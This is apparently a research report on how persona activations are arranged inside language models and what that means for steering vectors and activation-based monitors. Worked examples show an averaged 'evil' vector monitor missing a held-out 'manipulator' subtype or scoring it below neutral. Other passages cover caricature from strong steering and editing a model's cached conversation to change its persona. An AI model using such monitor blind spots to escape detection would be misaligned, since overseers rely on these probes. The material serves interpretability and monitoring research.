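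Neither concept is a persona, but if personas behave similarly, the standard recipe is a sensible choice for steering and a weak one for monitoring. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a smaller gap for detecting hallucinations, where the covariance correction raised the same measure from 83% to 92%. The correction needs more data because the covariance of a 4,096-number activation has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A few hundred responses aren't enough to estimate these reliably, so researchers have to blend their estimate with a simpler matrix.

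The direction is constant only if the two clouds have the same covariance. Zhu and Khalili (2026) point out in *WAQS* that $h$ no longer cancels when the covariances differ. Suppose that, on a single feature, neutral responses have mean 0 and variance 1, and evil ones have mean 2 and variance 4. The gradient is $0.5 + 0.75h$. At $h = -2$ it equals $-1$, so the evidence for evil grows as the activation moves away from the evil average, because evil responses vary more and produce most of the extreme values on both sides. The persona still has a single centre, so a steering direction that varies with the input is not in itself evidence for exemplars.

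### Stored cases

On the exemplar account, the density at $h$ is a sum of small bumps, one on each stored case $x_j$. With Gaussian bumps of width $\sigma$, the gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla_h \log \hat p_+(h) = \frac{m(h) - h}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m(h) = \frac{\sum_j e^{-\lVert h - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert h - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This follows from differentiating each bump. The bump on $x_j$ contributes a pull towards $x_j$, in proportion to its similarity to $h$. Adding these pulls and dividing by the total similarity gives a single pull towards $m(h)$, a weighted average in which nearby cases count most. Statisticians call the step from $h$ to $m(h)$ the mean shift. *Kernel Density Steering* (2025), which applies it to image restoration, notes that repeated steps lead a point uphill to a local peak of the density. An activation that starts near the villains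 therefore ends among them, and the same holds for the manipulators.

If the neutral responses are also stored cases, the gradient of the log-ratio subtracts their pull, and $h$ cancels here too:

$$\nabla_h \log\frac{\hat p_+(h)}{\hat p_-(h)} = \frac{m_+(h) - m_-(h)}{\sigma^2}$$

The exemplar account also gives a difference of means, but each mean gives more weight to cases near $h$, so the direction changes with $h$. As $\sigma$ grows, the weights become equal and the direction approaches that of the ordinary persona vector. An exemplar model of human choices likewise behaves like a prototype model when its sensitivity is low. The two accounts imply different steering only if $\sigma$ is small compared with the distances between cases.

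Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, start from a slightly different score, the average similarity to target cases minus the average similarity to other cases. If similarity is a plain dot product, following the gradient of this score is the same as adding the averaged vector. They also point out that averaging fails completely when the persona and neutral responses have the same average. The averaged vector is then zero, however different the two groups are, but a score with Gaussian similarity can still separate them.

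On the cluster account, the best shift for an activation is mostly that of its nearest cluster. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) proves that for a broad family of methods that steer with cluster shifts, the average of those shifts, weighted by cluster size, always equals the single persona vector. A method that gives every input nearly the same mixture of shifts therefore amounts to steering with the averaged vector, so comparing it with ordinary steering doesn't test whether a persona has clusters.

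### An evil persona with two clusters

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first represents harmful intent, and the second runs from smooth courtesy (negative) to open aggression (positive). Neutral responses centre on (0, 0). Half of the evil responses are from villains and centre on (1, 4), and the other half are from manipulators and centre on (1, −4). Each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

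The averaged vector is (1, 0), because aggression and courtesy cancel. Its length is 1, although each cluster's centre lies $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$ from the neutral centre. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) find that a higher average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the averaged vector predicts more effective steering. This report calls that average similarity directional agreement. Calculated from the cluster centres alone, it is $1/4.12 \approx 0.24$ in this example.

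Used as a monitor, the averaged vector separates evil from neutral responses by 1 standard deviation, so a cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies 69% of responses correctly. The villains are 4.12 standard deviations from neutral along the direction from neutral to the villains, so a probe in that direction would detect almost all of them. But it would give the average manipulator a score of −3.64, as if manipulators were much less evil than neutral responses.

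The averaged vector works worse for steering. Adding it once to the neutral centre moves the activation to (1, 0), which is 4 units from each cluster and as close as this vector can bring it. A researcher who sees little effect might scale the vector up to a length of 4.12, the distance from the neutral centre to each cluster. The activation then lands at (4.12, 0), which is 5.07 units from each cluster and farther away than where it started.

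Now apply the exemplar rule from (0.5, 1), a neutral activation that happens to lean slightly towards aggression. Treat each cluster's centre as one stored case and set $\sigma = 2$. The squared distances to the villains and manipulators are 9.25 and 25.25, so the similarities are $e^{-9.25/8} \approx 0.315$ and $e^{-25.25/8} \approx 0.043$. The villains get 88% of the weight and the manipulators 12%, which gives

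$$m(h) = 0.88\,(1, 4) + 0.12\,(1, -4) \approx (1, 3.05)$$

(The result uses unrounded weights.) The pull is now mostly upwards, towards the villains. From (0.5, −1), it would be towards (1, −3.05) and the manipulators. Only an activation exactly on the midline is pulled towards (1, 0), and nearly all neutral activations start off it because they have a spread of 1.

*MAST* (2026) reports this pattern in real activations from a model that answers questions about images. On all four tasks it examined, the overall average fell in the empty region between clusters. The cosine similarity between the averaged direction and the clusters' own directions was 0.36 to 0.65, depending on the task.

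If the villains are instead at (4, 3) and the manipulators at (4, −3), the two groups have more in common, and the averaged vector becomes (4, 0). It separates evil from neutral responses by 4 standard deviations, so the monitor detects both kinds of evil and classifies about 98% of responses correctly. But steering from the neutral centre leads to (4, 0), which is still 3 standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. Only about 1% of a cluster's own responses lie that far out.

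| | Clusters at (1, ±4) | Clusters at (4, ±3) |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Separation along the averaged vector | 1 | 4 |
| Separation along a cluster's own direction | 4.12 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the averaged probe | 69% | 98% |
| Accuracy of a probe that picks the nearest centre | 97% | 99% |
| Distance from the neutral centre to each cluster | 4.12 | 5 |
| Closest that averaged steering gets to a cluster | 4 | 3 |

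In the second arrangement, the average falls between the clusters even when directional agreement is as high as 0.80, where the individual differences mostly point the same way.

### Why a strong vector produces a caricature

Even if a persona is a compact cloud, a steered model may not write like a typical member of it. A persona vector captures how the persona differs from neutral responses, and a steering strength above 1 exaggerates those differences, much as a caricature exaggerates how a face differs from the average.

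Suppose malice is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 in neutral responses and 2 in evil ones. Adding the vector once to an average neutral response gives a malice of 2, which is typical of the evil persona. Adding it three times gives 6, which is 4 standard deviations above the evil average. Only about 1 evil response in 30,000 is that malicious. But the odds that a response is evil keep rising with malice. If evil and neutral responses are equally common, the odds are about 7 to 1 at a malice of 2 and 22,000 to 1 at 6. A monitor based on these odds would therefore give the exaggerated response a much higher score for evil than a typical evil response.

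Subtracting the neutral average causes the overshoot. A rule that sought the most typical evil activation would follow the gradient of $\log p_+$ alone, which is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - h)$ and falls to zero at the evil centre. Adding the push away from neutral makes the gradient constant, so it no longer gives the researcher a stopping point. The exemplar log-ratio has the same problem, because $m_+(h) - m_-(h)$ needn't be zero when $h$ reaches an evil case. A caricature at high strength is therefore not evidence for a prototype. The strength at which it appears also depends on the starting point, since a response that is already typically evil overshoots after a single addition.

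When there are several clusters, the averaged vector exaggerates only the traits they share. At (4.12, 0) in the first arrangement, the persona has more than four times the harmful intent of an average villain or manipulator, but lacks the villain's aggression and the manipulator's courtesy. If "evil" is an ideal-based category, like diet foods, a judge might score this exaggerated persona higher than any real member.

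### Predictions for four arrangements

One useful test of the two arrangements is an atypical input, whose activation is far from those of the extraction prompts. If the cases form a compact cloud with equal covariances, the averaged direction is still right for such an input, although the amount of steering may be wrong. *IDEEA* (2026) argues that the best direction can differ between inputs even when a concept occupies a cohesive region, so a single vector over-corrects some inputs and under-corrects others. If the cases are scattered, an atypical input may resemble no stored case, and then no direction has much support. Dalili and colleagues reduce or switch off steering for atypical inputs, which is sensible if the cases are scattered but would withhold a working vector if they form a compact cloud.

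The accounts' predictions differ most for held-out subtypes. Suppose researchers make the evil vector mostly from villains and then use it to detect manipulators. If the evil examples form a compact cloud, the mixture hardly matters. If they form clusters at (1, 4) for villains and (1, −4) for manipulators, a set of 90% villains and 10% manipulators gives the vector (1, 3.2). The average manipulator then scores −3.52, only slightly better than the −3.64 from villains alone. Manipulators score above neutral responses only once they make up about 47% of the evil examples, so adding a few examples of a neglected subtype would not fix the detector.

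A persona's cases may also vary continuously along a curved surface. An averaged vector then works near where researchers measured it and becomes less accurate farther away. For activations on a circle of radius 10, a push of 3 units along the tangent ends 0.44 units off the circle and a push of 6 units ends 1.66 off, so doubling the strength nearly quadruples the error. *Curveball Steering* (2026) replaces the straight push with steps that adapt to the local shape. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, these local directions fell into clusters, so a real persona may combine clusters with a curved surface.

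Researchers can also compare the averaged vector with a nearest-neighbour probe, which classifies a new activation by the labels of the activations most similar to it. The probe should do much better than the average when cases are clustered or scattered, provided that the labelled set covers them. Its performance also depends on how researchers prepare that set. Zubek and Kuncheva describe a common cleaning method that deletes any example whose neighbours mostly have a different label. This removes noise, but it would also remove a rare kind of evil response that lies among neutral ones. Another method starts with a small set and adds examples that the set misclassifies, which tends to keep exceptions.

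| Arrangement | Atypical inputs | Held-out subtypes | Large steering strengths | Nearest-neighbour probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compact cloud | Same direction works, though the amount may be wrong | Vector transfers well | Caricature of one character, then broken text | Little better than a good linear probe |
| Several clusters | Best direction depends on the nearest cluster | Vector may miss the subtype or score it below neutral | Caricature of what the clusters share, then broken text | Better, if the labelled set covers every cluster |
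| Curved surface | Vector becomes less accurate with distance | Works for neighbouring subtypes and fades for others | Leaves the surface faster and faster | Better, if labelled cases lie all along the surface |
| Scattered cases | No reliable direction far from known cases | Little transfer | Weak or erratic effects, then broken text | Best of the simple probes, but only near labelled cases |

The predictions for a compact cloud assume equal covariances, and those for scattered cases assume that the cases share little. Very strong steering should eventually break the model's text under all four arrangements, so incoherence at high strength is not evidence against a prototype. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which too little steering changes nothing and too much damages performance. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage as activations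 leaving the region that later layers can decode reliably, and assumes no particular shape for that region.

Every arrangement also predicts that a persona's responses will score higher on average than neutral ones along their own averaged vector. The gap between the two average scores is the length of the vector, which is positive whenever the averages differ. A monitor will therefore almost always pass this check on its own extraction data. A subtype that researchers left out of the extraction set is a harder test, because it should score high if the persona's responses form a compact cloud but could score below neutral if they form separate clusters.

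## Do neural networks form summaries or rely on particular cases?

Training a classifier can push all members of a class towards a single point, which then serves as the class's prototype. Attention moves information between tokens by looking up earlier tokens by similarity, much like the exemplar model in psychology. A language model learns to classify and also uses attention, so its design alone doesn't show which account fits its personas.

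### Collapse towards the average

The clearest case of networks forming prototypes comes from image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three designs on seven sets of labelled images. They kept training after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. At that stage a network can still reduce its loss (the penalty that training minimises) by becoming more confident.

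Four changes then occurred together in the last layer, and Papyan and colleagues named them neural collapse. The activations for each class converged on their average. The class averages spread out until they were equally far from the overall average and at equal, maximal angles to each other. (With ten classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/9.) The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average. Finally, the network's decision became a choice of the nearest average:

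$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \;\to\; \arg\min_c\,\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the final layer's weights and bias for class $c$, and $\mu_c$ is the class average. The right-hand side is a prototype rule. If an evil persona and neutral responses both collapsed in this way, every evil activation would equal its class average, and the averaged vector would lose no information.

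These measurements cover only the last layer and the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the result for training images but reports that a standard network did not collapse on new ones. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that neither network activations nor recordings from the visual cortex support a full collapse to one point per class.

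### Why language models keep their spread

A language model is a classifier too, with every possible next token as a class. But Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language modelling meets none of the usual conditions for collapse. There are far more classes than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually stops long before the loss approaches zero. The same context can also have several correct continuations. More than half of the children's stories in their training data begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of those.

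Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, with up to 205 million parameters, on these stories. With more scale and training, the models moved partway towards collapse. Activations for the same next token varied less relative to the distance between the averages for different tokens, and the models' choices agreed more often with the nearest-average rule. Models closer to collapse also predicted new text better, even among models that differed only in their random seed.

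The first trend may partly reflect how they measured it. Their measure divides the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class averages, rather than the standard square. Doubling every activation would therefore cut their measure to a quarter, even though the classes would be exactly as mixed as before. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that a measure of this kind had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the same work.

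Abrahao instead divided the total variance of activations into shares, which don't depend on units. The 14 models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped activations by the next token, then sorted the tokens into ten broad categories. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the variance, and differences between the broad categories made up only 4–12%. The exception, GPT-2 XL, had shares of 69% and 28%. Larger models were not consistently closer to collapse.

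Abrahao argues that the spread is stored information that training will not remove. Suppose a category contains colour words. To predict "green" after one sentence and "blue" after another, the model needs different activations for the two sentences. Abrahao proved for the binary case that the spread within a category must be at least proportional to

$$I(\text{token};\,\text{context} \mid \text{category}),$$

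the amount that the context reveals about the next token once the category is known. In four real models, this quantity predicted how far apart the averages of different tokens in a category lay, but it did not predict total variance. The evidence is therefore stronger for the small share of variance between tokens than for the large share within them.

The same reasoning applies to personas, whose responses also differ in topic and wording, although nobody has proved a version of the theorem for them. A persona can have a prototype only in the weaker sense that its activations share a centre.

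A shared centre can still be very useful when it accounts for little of the variance. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, and the centres of evil and neutral responses are 6 units apart. If there are equal numbers of each, the difference between the groups accounts for 0.9% of the total variance. Yet a cut-off halfway between the centres classifies 99.9% of responses correctly, because the groups differ along one direction and almost all the remaining variance lies along others.

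Clustering algorithms divide any cloud of points into clusters, even one with no natural groups. When Abrahao applied one to featureless Gaussian clouds with the same covariance as real activations, the separation between clusters came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the real result. The comparison is strict because the covariance partly reflects the real categories, but clusters of persona activations should have to pass a similar test.

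### Attention as an exemplar model

Attention happens in parallel units called heads. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, each head computes a key and a value for every token. The key works as an index of what the token has to offer, and the value holds the information itself. The head also computes a query for the current token and compares it with the earlier keys. With a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, and $d$ numbers in each key, the head's output is

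$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The generalised context model has the same form if $y_j$ is 1 for stored cases in category A and 0 for those in category B:

$$P(A \mid i) = \sum_j a_j y_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{-c\,d_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{-c\,d_{im}}}$$

Both formulas compare the current item with each stored one, turn the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and take a weighted average. One uses a dot product and the other a distance, but these are closely related:

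$$q \cdot k_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k_j\rVert^2 - \lVert q - k_j\rVert^2\right)$$

The term $\lVert q\rVert^2$ is the same for every earlier token, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. If all keys have the same length, $\lVert k_j\rVert^2$ cancels too, and the attention weights are exactly those of an exemplar model with Gaussian similarity and $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d}$. If the keys differ in length, longer ones get extra weight, somewhat like exemplars with stronger memory traces.

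Attention does not make a language model an exemplar model of personas. The items it looks up are tokens in the current conversation, while the evil characters in the training data affect the model only through its weights. By the middle layers, an earlier token's activation may also summarise everything before it, so a head that looks up a single token could be retrieving a prototype.

The model also learns what counts as similar in attention. It computes queries and keys with different weights, so a token's query need not match its own key best, and a head can learn to match a verb to its subject rather than to another verb. The head then returns a value, which can hold quite different information from the key it matched.

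An attention head can also average over earlier tokens instead of retrieving one. If three earlier tokens have scores of 8, 4 and 0, the first gets 98% of the weight, so the head mostly retrieves that token. If their scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the weights are 37%, 33% and 30%, and the output is close to a plain average, as in an exemplar model with low sensitivity.

Some evidence indicates that a transformer can change strategy as it sees more examples. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, trained a six-layer transformer on thousands of category-learning tasks written by a language model. They then froze its weights, so it could learn a new task only by attending to earlier examples and their labels. It relied more on an exemplar-like strategy as learning went on, as people do in some experiments.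 This suggests that attention can support either a prototype or an exemplar strategy.

### Sorting with network representations

Another test applies prototype and exemplar models to a network's representations from outside the network. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) did this in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* to predict how people classify photographs. They collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 small images in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They represented each image in five ways, from raw pixels to the last layer of an image classifier, and fitted both kinds of model to people's choices.

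The choice of representation mattered much more than the choice of model. With the best representations, prototype models that could weight the features performed about as well as exemplar models. This was surprising because laboratory studies with simple shapes had mostly favoured exemplars. The preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), reported that prototypes outperformed exemplars, but the published paper reports only that they can perform comparably.

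High dimensionality explains part of the result. A prototype model that weights features the same way for every category has flat boundaries, which is a serious limitation with two or three features. With $d$ features, however, a flat boundary can separate any $d + 1$ points in general position, whatever their labels. In Battleday and colleagues' simulations of complicated categories, exemplar models did better in low dimensions if they had enough examples, but the two did equally well in high dimensions.

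A researcher who fits a persona probe to 400 responses, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers, can almost always find a flat boundary that perfectly separates the evil responses from the neutral ones, even after shuffling the labels. The researcher can show that the probe has found a real difference only by testing it on responses that were not used to fit it.

Training an image classifier forces its classes to be separable by flat boundaries in the last layer, which may also have favoured the prototype models. Battleday and colleagues point out that the models also performed comparably on raw pixels, which this training had not shaped. In any case, their study tested which rule predicts people's choices, and the networks themselves might use a different one.

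*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used the language model Llama 3 70B for its test with everyday objects, in which the nearest-average rule performed slightly better. The researchers gave the model definitions of objects, each followed by an arrow and the object's name. For a new definition, they recorded the activation at the arrow, just before the model named the object. They then sorted 962 objects into 23 categories, leaving out each object in turn when computing the averages.

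| Set of category labels | Nearest average | Similarity to individual members |
|---|---|---|
| THINGSplus | 90.87% | 87.46% |
| Original THINGS | 92.37% | 88.63% |

On THINGSplus, the gap between the two rules comes to about 33 objects. The exemplar rule lost even though the researchers tuned its sensitivity $\beta$ for the best accuracy, while the prototype rule had nothing to tune. The best value was 100, so a member whose similarity to the new object was 0.05 lower than another's counted for less than 1% as much. The exemplar rule therefore relied on a few close neighbours and could easily go wrong when one of them belonged to another category. The prototype rule uses an average, which is less sensitive to odd neighbours.

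I think this is good evidence that categories such as animals and food have useful centres in the model's activations. It is weaker evidence about personas, which may not be as tidy. The researchers note that the model need not use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

*Abstraction via exemplars?* (Misra and Kim, 2023) tested the own behaviour of BERT, an older language model, using invented words such as "wug" and "dax". The model saw each word in a sentence that revealed its part of speech, such as "I saw a wug run", and training could change only the list of numbers that represents the new word. During training, those numbers moved towards the ones for familiar words with the same part of speech.

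Misra and Kim then created representations for new words without training them. They reduced the word representations to two dimensions, picked random points from the region that known nouns or adjectives occupied, and converted those points back into full representations. BERT preferred the word of the right type in 70–93% of tests, depending on the pair of types, where guessing would give 50%. A random point in the right region was often good enough, so a new word's representation didn't have to copy a particular word or be at the exact centre of the region. But the region exists only because of the many words the model learned. Misra and Kim conclude that something like abstraction can emerge from compressed traces of examples.

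### Examples in the prompt and steering vectors

Attention also lets a language model learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In the Llama study, researchers tested how much one example affects the model's answer. They put a definition in the prompt with a false label, such as a random letter, and then asked for the name of the object with the same definition. When this was the only example, the model copied the false label. As they added correct examples of other objects, the model increasingly gave the right name.

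A simple exemplar model would have trouble explaining this, because the false example matches the question perfectly and should keep most of the weight. The other examples seem to have indicated what kind of task the model was doing. The smaller Llama 3 8B recovered less well, especially from meaningless labels, so the balance between copying a case and following a general pattern may depend on model size.

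Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples and steering vectors as two ways to change the same belief. The belief is the probability the model assigns to a concept, such as "I am writing as a psychopath". Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior probability. In simplified form, with $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, the log-odds of the concept are

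$$\log \frac{p(c)}{1 - p(c)} = b + a\,m + \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $a$ is the effect of steering, $\gamma$ is the weight of the examples, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. The effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds but not in probability. For example, let $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds. The initial probability is 0.2%. Steering alone raises it to 1.8% and 16 examples alone raise it to 12%, but together they raise it to 50%. A weak steering vector could therefore seem harmless in a short test but have a large effect in a long conversation.

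Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model had to say whether it would make each of 1,000 statements. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers in character. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

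A vector that replaces a set of demonstrations is often called a task vector, and we can use the formula to calculate how many examples it replaces. In the example above, the model needs 36 examples to reach 50% without steering, 16 if steering adds 2, and 4 if steering adds 4. But this substitution makes sense only if the examples select something the model can already do. If they taught arbitrary pairs, such as a different code word for each of 100 people, the vector would have to hold all 100 pairs, and making the model more confident that it should use code words would not help.

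The good fit supports using averaged vectors, because the researchers made theirs from a difference of means and one vector had a predictable effect across many prompts. It is weaker evidence about what a persona is, because the formula treats each persona as a single concept and the answers were only "yes" or "no". The experiment was therefore unlikely to find, say, two kinds of psychopath that respond to different vectors.

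### Editing the memory of a conversation

If a model retrieves its persona from earlier in a conversation, changing what it stored there should change its current persona. Beckmann and Butlin tested this with the open model Qwen 3 32B. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which the user gradually leads the model to focus on its own experience, until it claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call the resulting character Aura.

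To see what happens to the persona while the model reads the user's messages, they first compared an ordinary run with one in which they kept the model close to its default assistant character only while it was writing. This changed the model's position on the Assistant Axis during its own turns, but during the user's turns the position was nearly the same in both runs. The model seems to use the axis to represent the user while it reads, so something else has to carry its own persona over to the next reply.

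The stored keys and values could do this. A model caches them to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Beckmann and Butlin loaded an Aura conversation into the model, then edited the cache at layers 32 to 47 by shifting the entries for the assistant's tokens along the Assistant Axis by about 15%. They left the text and the entries for the user's tokens unchanged.

They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a "language model". They also collected ten answers to each of 12 questions about subjects such as inner experience and AI safety. Another language model scored these answers from 0 for the assistant to 9 for Aura, and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

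This is good evidence that the stored activations help to cause the persona, because nothing in the text had changed. A modest change in one direction, at some layers and only in the assistant's own turns, was enough to change the answer. This is more informative than showing only that the cache matters, which is expected because a transformer has no other way to use earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin describe the results as preliminary and claim only that the model reconstructs its persona "at least in part" in this way. The remaining score of 2.1 could come from the user's messages, the unedited layers or an edit that was too small.

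The experiment does not show that the model stores Aura as a set of exemplars. The edit followed the Assistant Axis, which is a difference between averages, and it changed all the assistant's turns at once. The model might have looked up a few particular replies, averaged over all of them, or read a summary from one late token. Editing one turn at a time would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model retrieves particular cases, editing the turn most relevant to the question should have the largest effect, and a different question should make a different turn matter most. If it averages, the effect should depend mainly on how many tokens the researchers edit.

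The ten answers came from the same conversation, so they show that the effect is reliable in that conversation but not that it occurs in others. An equally large edit in a random direction would test whether the Assistant Axis matters or whether any disturbance makes the model fall back on its default character. The edit also covered both keys and values, so it could have changed which tokens the model retrieved from or what it retrieved.

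A related test suggests that a trace of an earlier state can remain in the cache with almost no visible effect until a later message leads the model to use it. In *qwen introspection*, a researcher steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept only while the model was building the cache for the first part of a conversation, then turned the steering off and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports that the injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the model had no further information, but from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document about introspection in language models.

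## How are persona activations arranged?

Researchers have mapped the activations of hundreds or thousands of personas in open language models. Personas differ mainly along 4 to 23 directions, depending on the model and the method. It is less clear whether personas vary continuously or fall into separate regions. Nearly all the maps represent each persona by an average, so they show little about how one persona's responses are spread, which is where the prototype and exemplar accounts disagree.

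### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues mapped three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. A language model then judged whether each response played the role fully, somewhat (still identifying as an AI but showing some of the character) or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the activations for the other two separately, so one role could have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

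Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Capturing 70% of the variance between these role vectors took only 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was almost the same in all three models, with evaluators and consultants near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. Later components were less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, while in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

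The components capture much less of the variation in ordinary use. Across 18,777 assistant responses from a public chat dataset, they accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. Persona itself probably accounts for less than the components do, because a change of topic can also move activations along the same directions. For example, almost any character sounds more like an engineer when answering a debugging question.

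The default assistant sits at the edge of the map. Lu and colleagues located it by averaging responses to the same questions with no system prompt, or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component. On the other nine of the top ten components it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end, so it was unusual in only one respect. They defined the Assistant Axis to capture this:

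$$a_l = \bar h_l^{\,\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_l^{(r)}$$

Here $\bar h_l^{\,\text{assistant}}$ is the assistant's average activation at layer $l$, and $\bar h_l^{(r)}$ is the average for the $r$-th of $R$ fully played roles. In the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages for other models, because the first component in those models might represent something else.

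One end of this axis is the average of the assistant persona's responses. The other is an average over many characters, from analysts to ghosts, and may not resemble any of them. A model that moves away from the assistant along this axis is therefore not moving towards any particular character.

### A curved surface of 2,000 personas

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) questioned whether the distance between two personas should be measured along a straight line. They used about 1,500 synthetic personas, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, and 500 literary characters. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 40 questions as each persona. For every response, Xu and colleagues took the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation for a neutral response to the same question. They then averaged the 40 differences for each persona.

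Xu and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many dimensions personas vary in within the neighbourhood of each persona. Both gave 15 to 23, depending on the model. This is compatible with the 4 to 19 components in the role map, which is the number needed to account for 70% of the variance across the whole map.

To measure distance along the surface, they linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route along the links. This is like measuring the distance between two cities over the ground instead of through the Earth. They counted a step as longer if it went in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ.

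Xu and colleagues tested this distance against behaviour. They had the personas answer 150 further questions and used the answers to form 10,000 triples. Each triple had an anchor persona, a second persona that behaved similarly, and a third whose behaviour differed from the anchor's at least three times as much. A good distance should place the second persona closer to the anchor than the third, which guessing would get right half the time. The table compares the two distances, and also two steering methods described below it. The first five rows are for Llama-3.1-8B.

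| Measure | Straight line | Path along the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Triples ordered correctly, all | 62.1% | 68.2% |
| Triples ordered correctly, most curved quarter | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| Triples ordered correctly, flattest quarter | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Coherence of blended personas, most curved pairs | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Coherence of blended personas, flattest pairs | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Human rating of naturalness (1–5), most curved pairs | 3.18 | 3.91 |
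| Human rating of naturalness (1–5), flattest pairs | 3.65 | 3.72 |

Curvature accounts for only part of the 6.1-point gain, since a flat distance that gives more weight to rare directions already reached 64.3%. The best distance still got almost a third of the triples wrong, even though they were easy ones, so position on the map predicts how a persona will behave, but only weakly.

In the steering experiment, Xu and colleagues blended 200 pairs of personas. They steered the model to ten points between the two personas in each pair, along either the straight line or the curved path. In one example, they blended the paediatrician with a confrontational trial lawyer and asked how to respond to a colleague's public criticism. Halfway along the straight line, the model said it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism" and then contradicted itself. Halfway along the curved path, it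 calmly accepted the valid points and asked for a follow-up meeting to present its evidence.

The same thing happened across the 50 most curved pairs. Xu and colleagues measured coherence by how similar a persona's responses were over 20 turns. Coherence was 0.72 at both ends, 0.43 halfway along the straight line and 0.66 halfway along the curved path. A bland character that repeats itself would also score well on this measure, but the human ratings show a similar pattern.

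At the two ends, both methods add the same vector, so the curved path has no advantage for a researcher who wants the full lawyer persona. It matters for blends, including persona vectors made from several different characters. The halfway point on the straight line is the average of the paediatrician and lawyer vectors, and its incoherence is good evidence that the average of two personas needn't be a persona. Weak steering seems to explain little of this incoherence. Averaging two vectors that point in different directions does give a shorter vector, but a method that follows an arc, and so avoids most of this shortening, raised coherence for these pairs only from 0.58 to 0.60.

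The evidence that the surface is smooth is weaker. Two thousand points are very few for tracing a surface with about 20 dimensions, since even a grid with only two points per dimension would need about a million. A route that passes through real personas would also do better than a straight line if the personas formed separate clumps. In simulations with 5,000 points on a two-dimensional surface, the estimated distances had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. The correlation fell to 0.86 when the surface lay in a ten-dimensional space, and Xu and colleagues expect lower accuracy on real personas.

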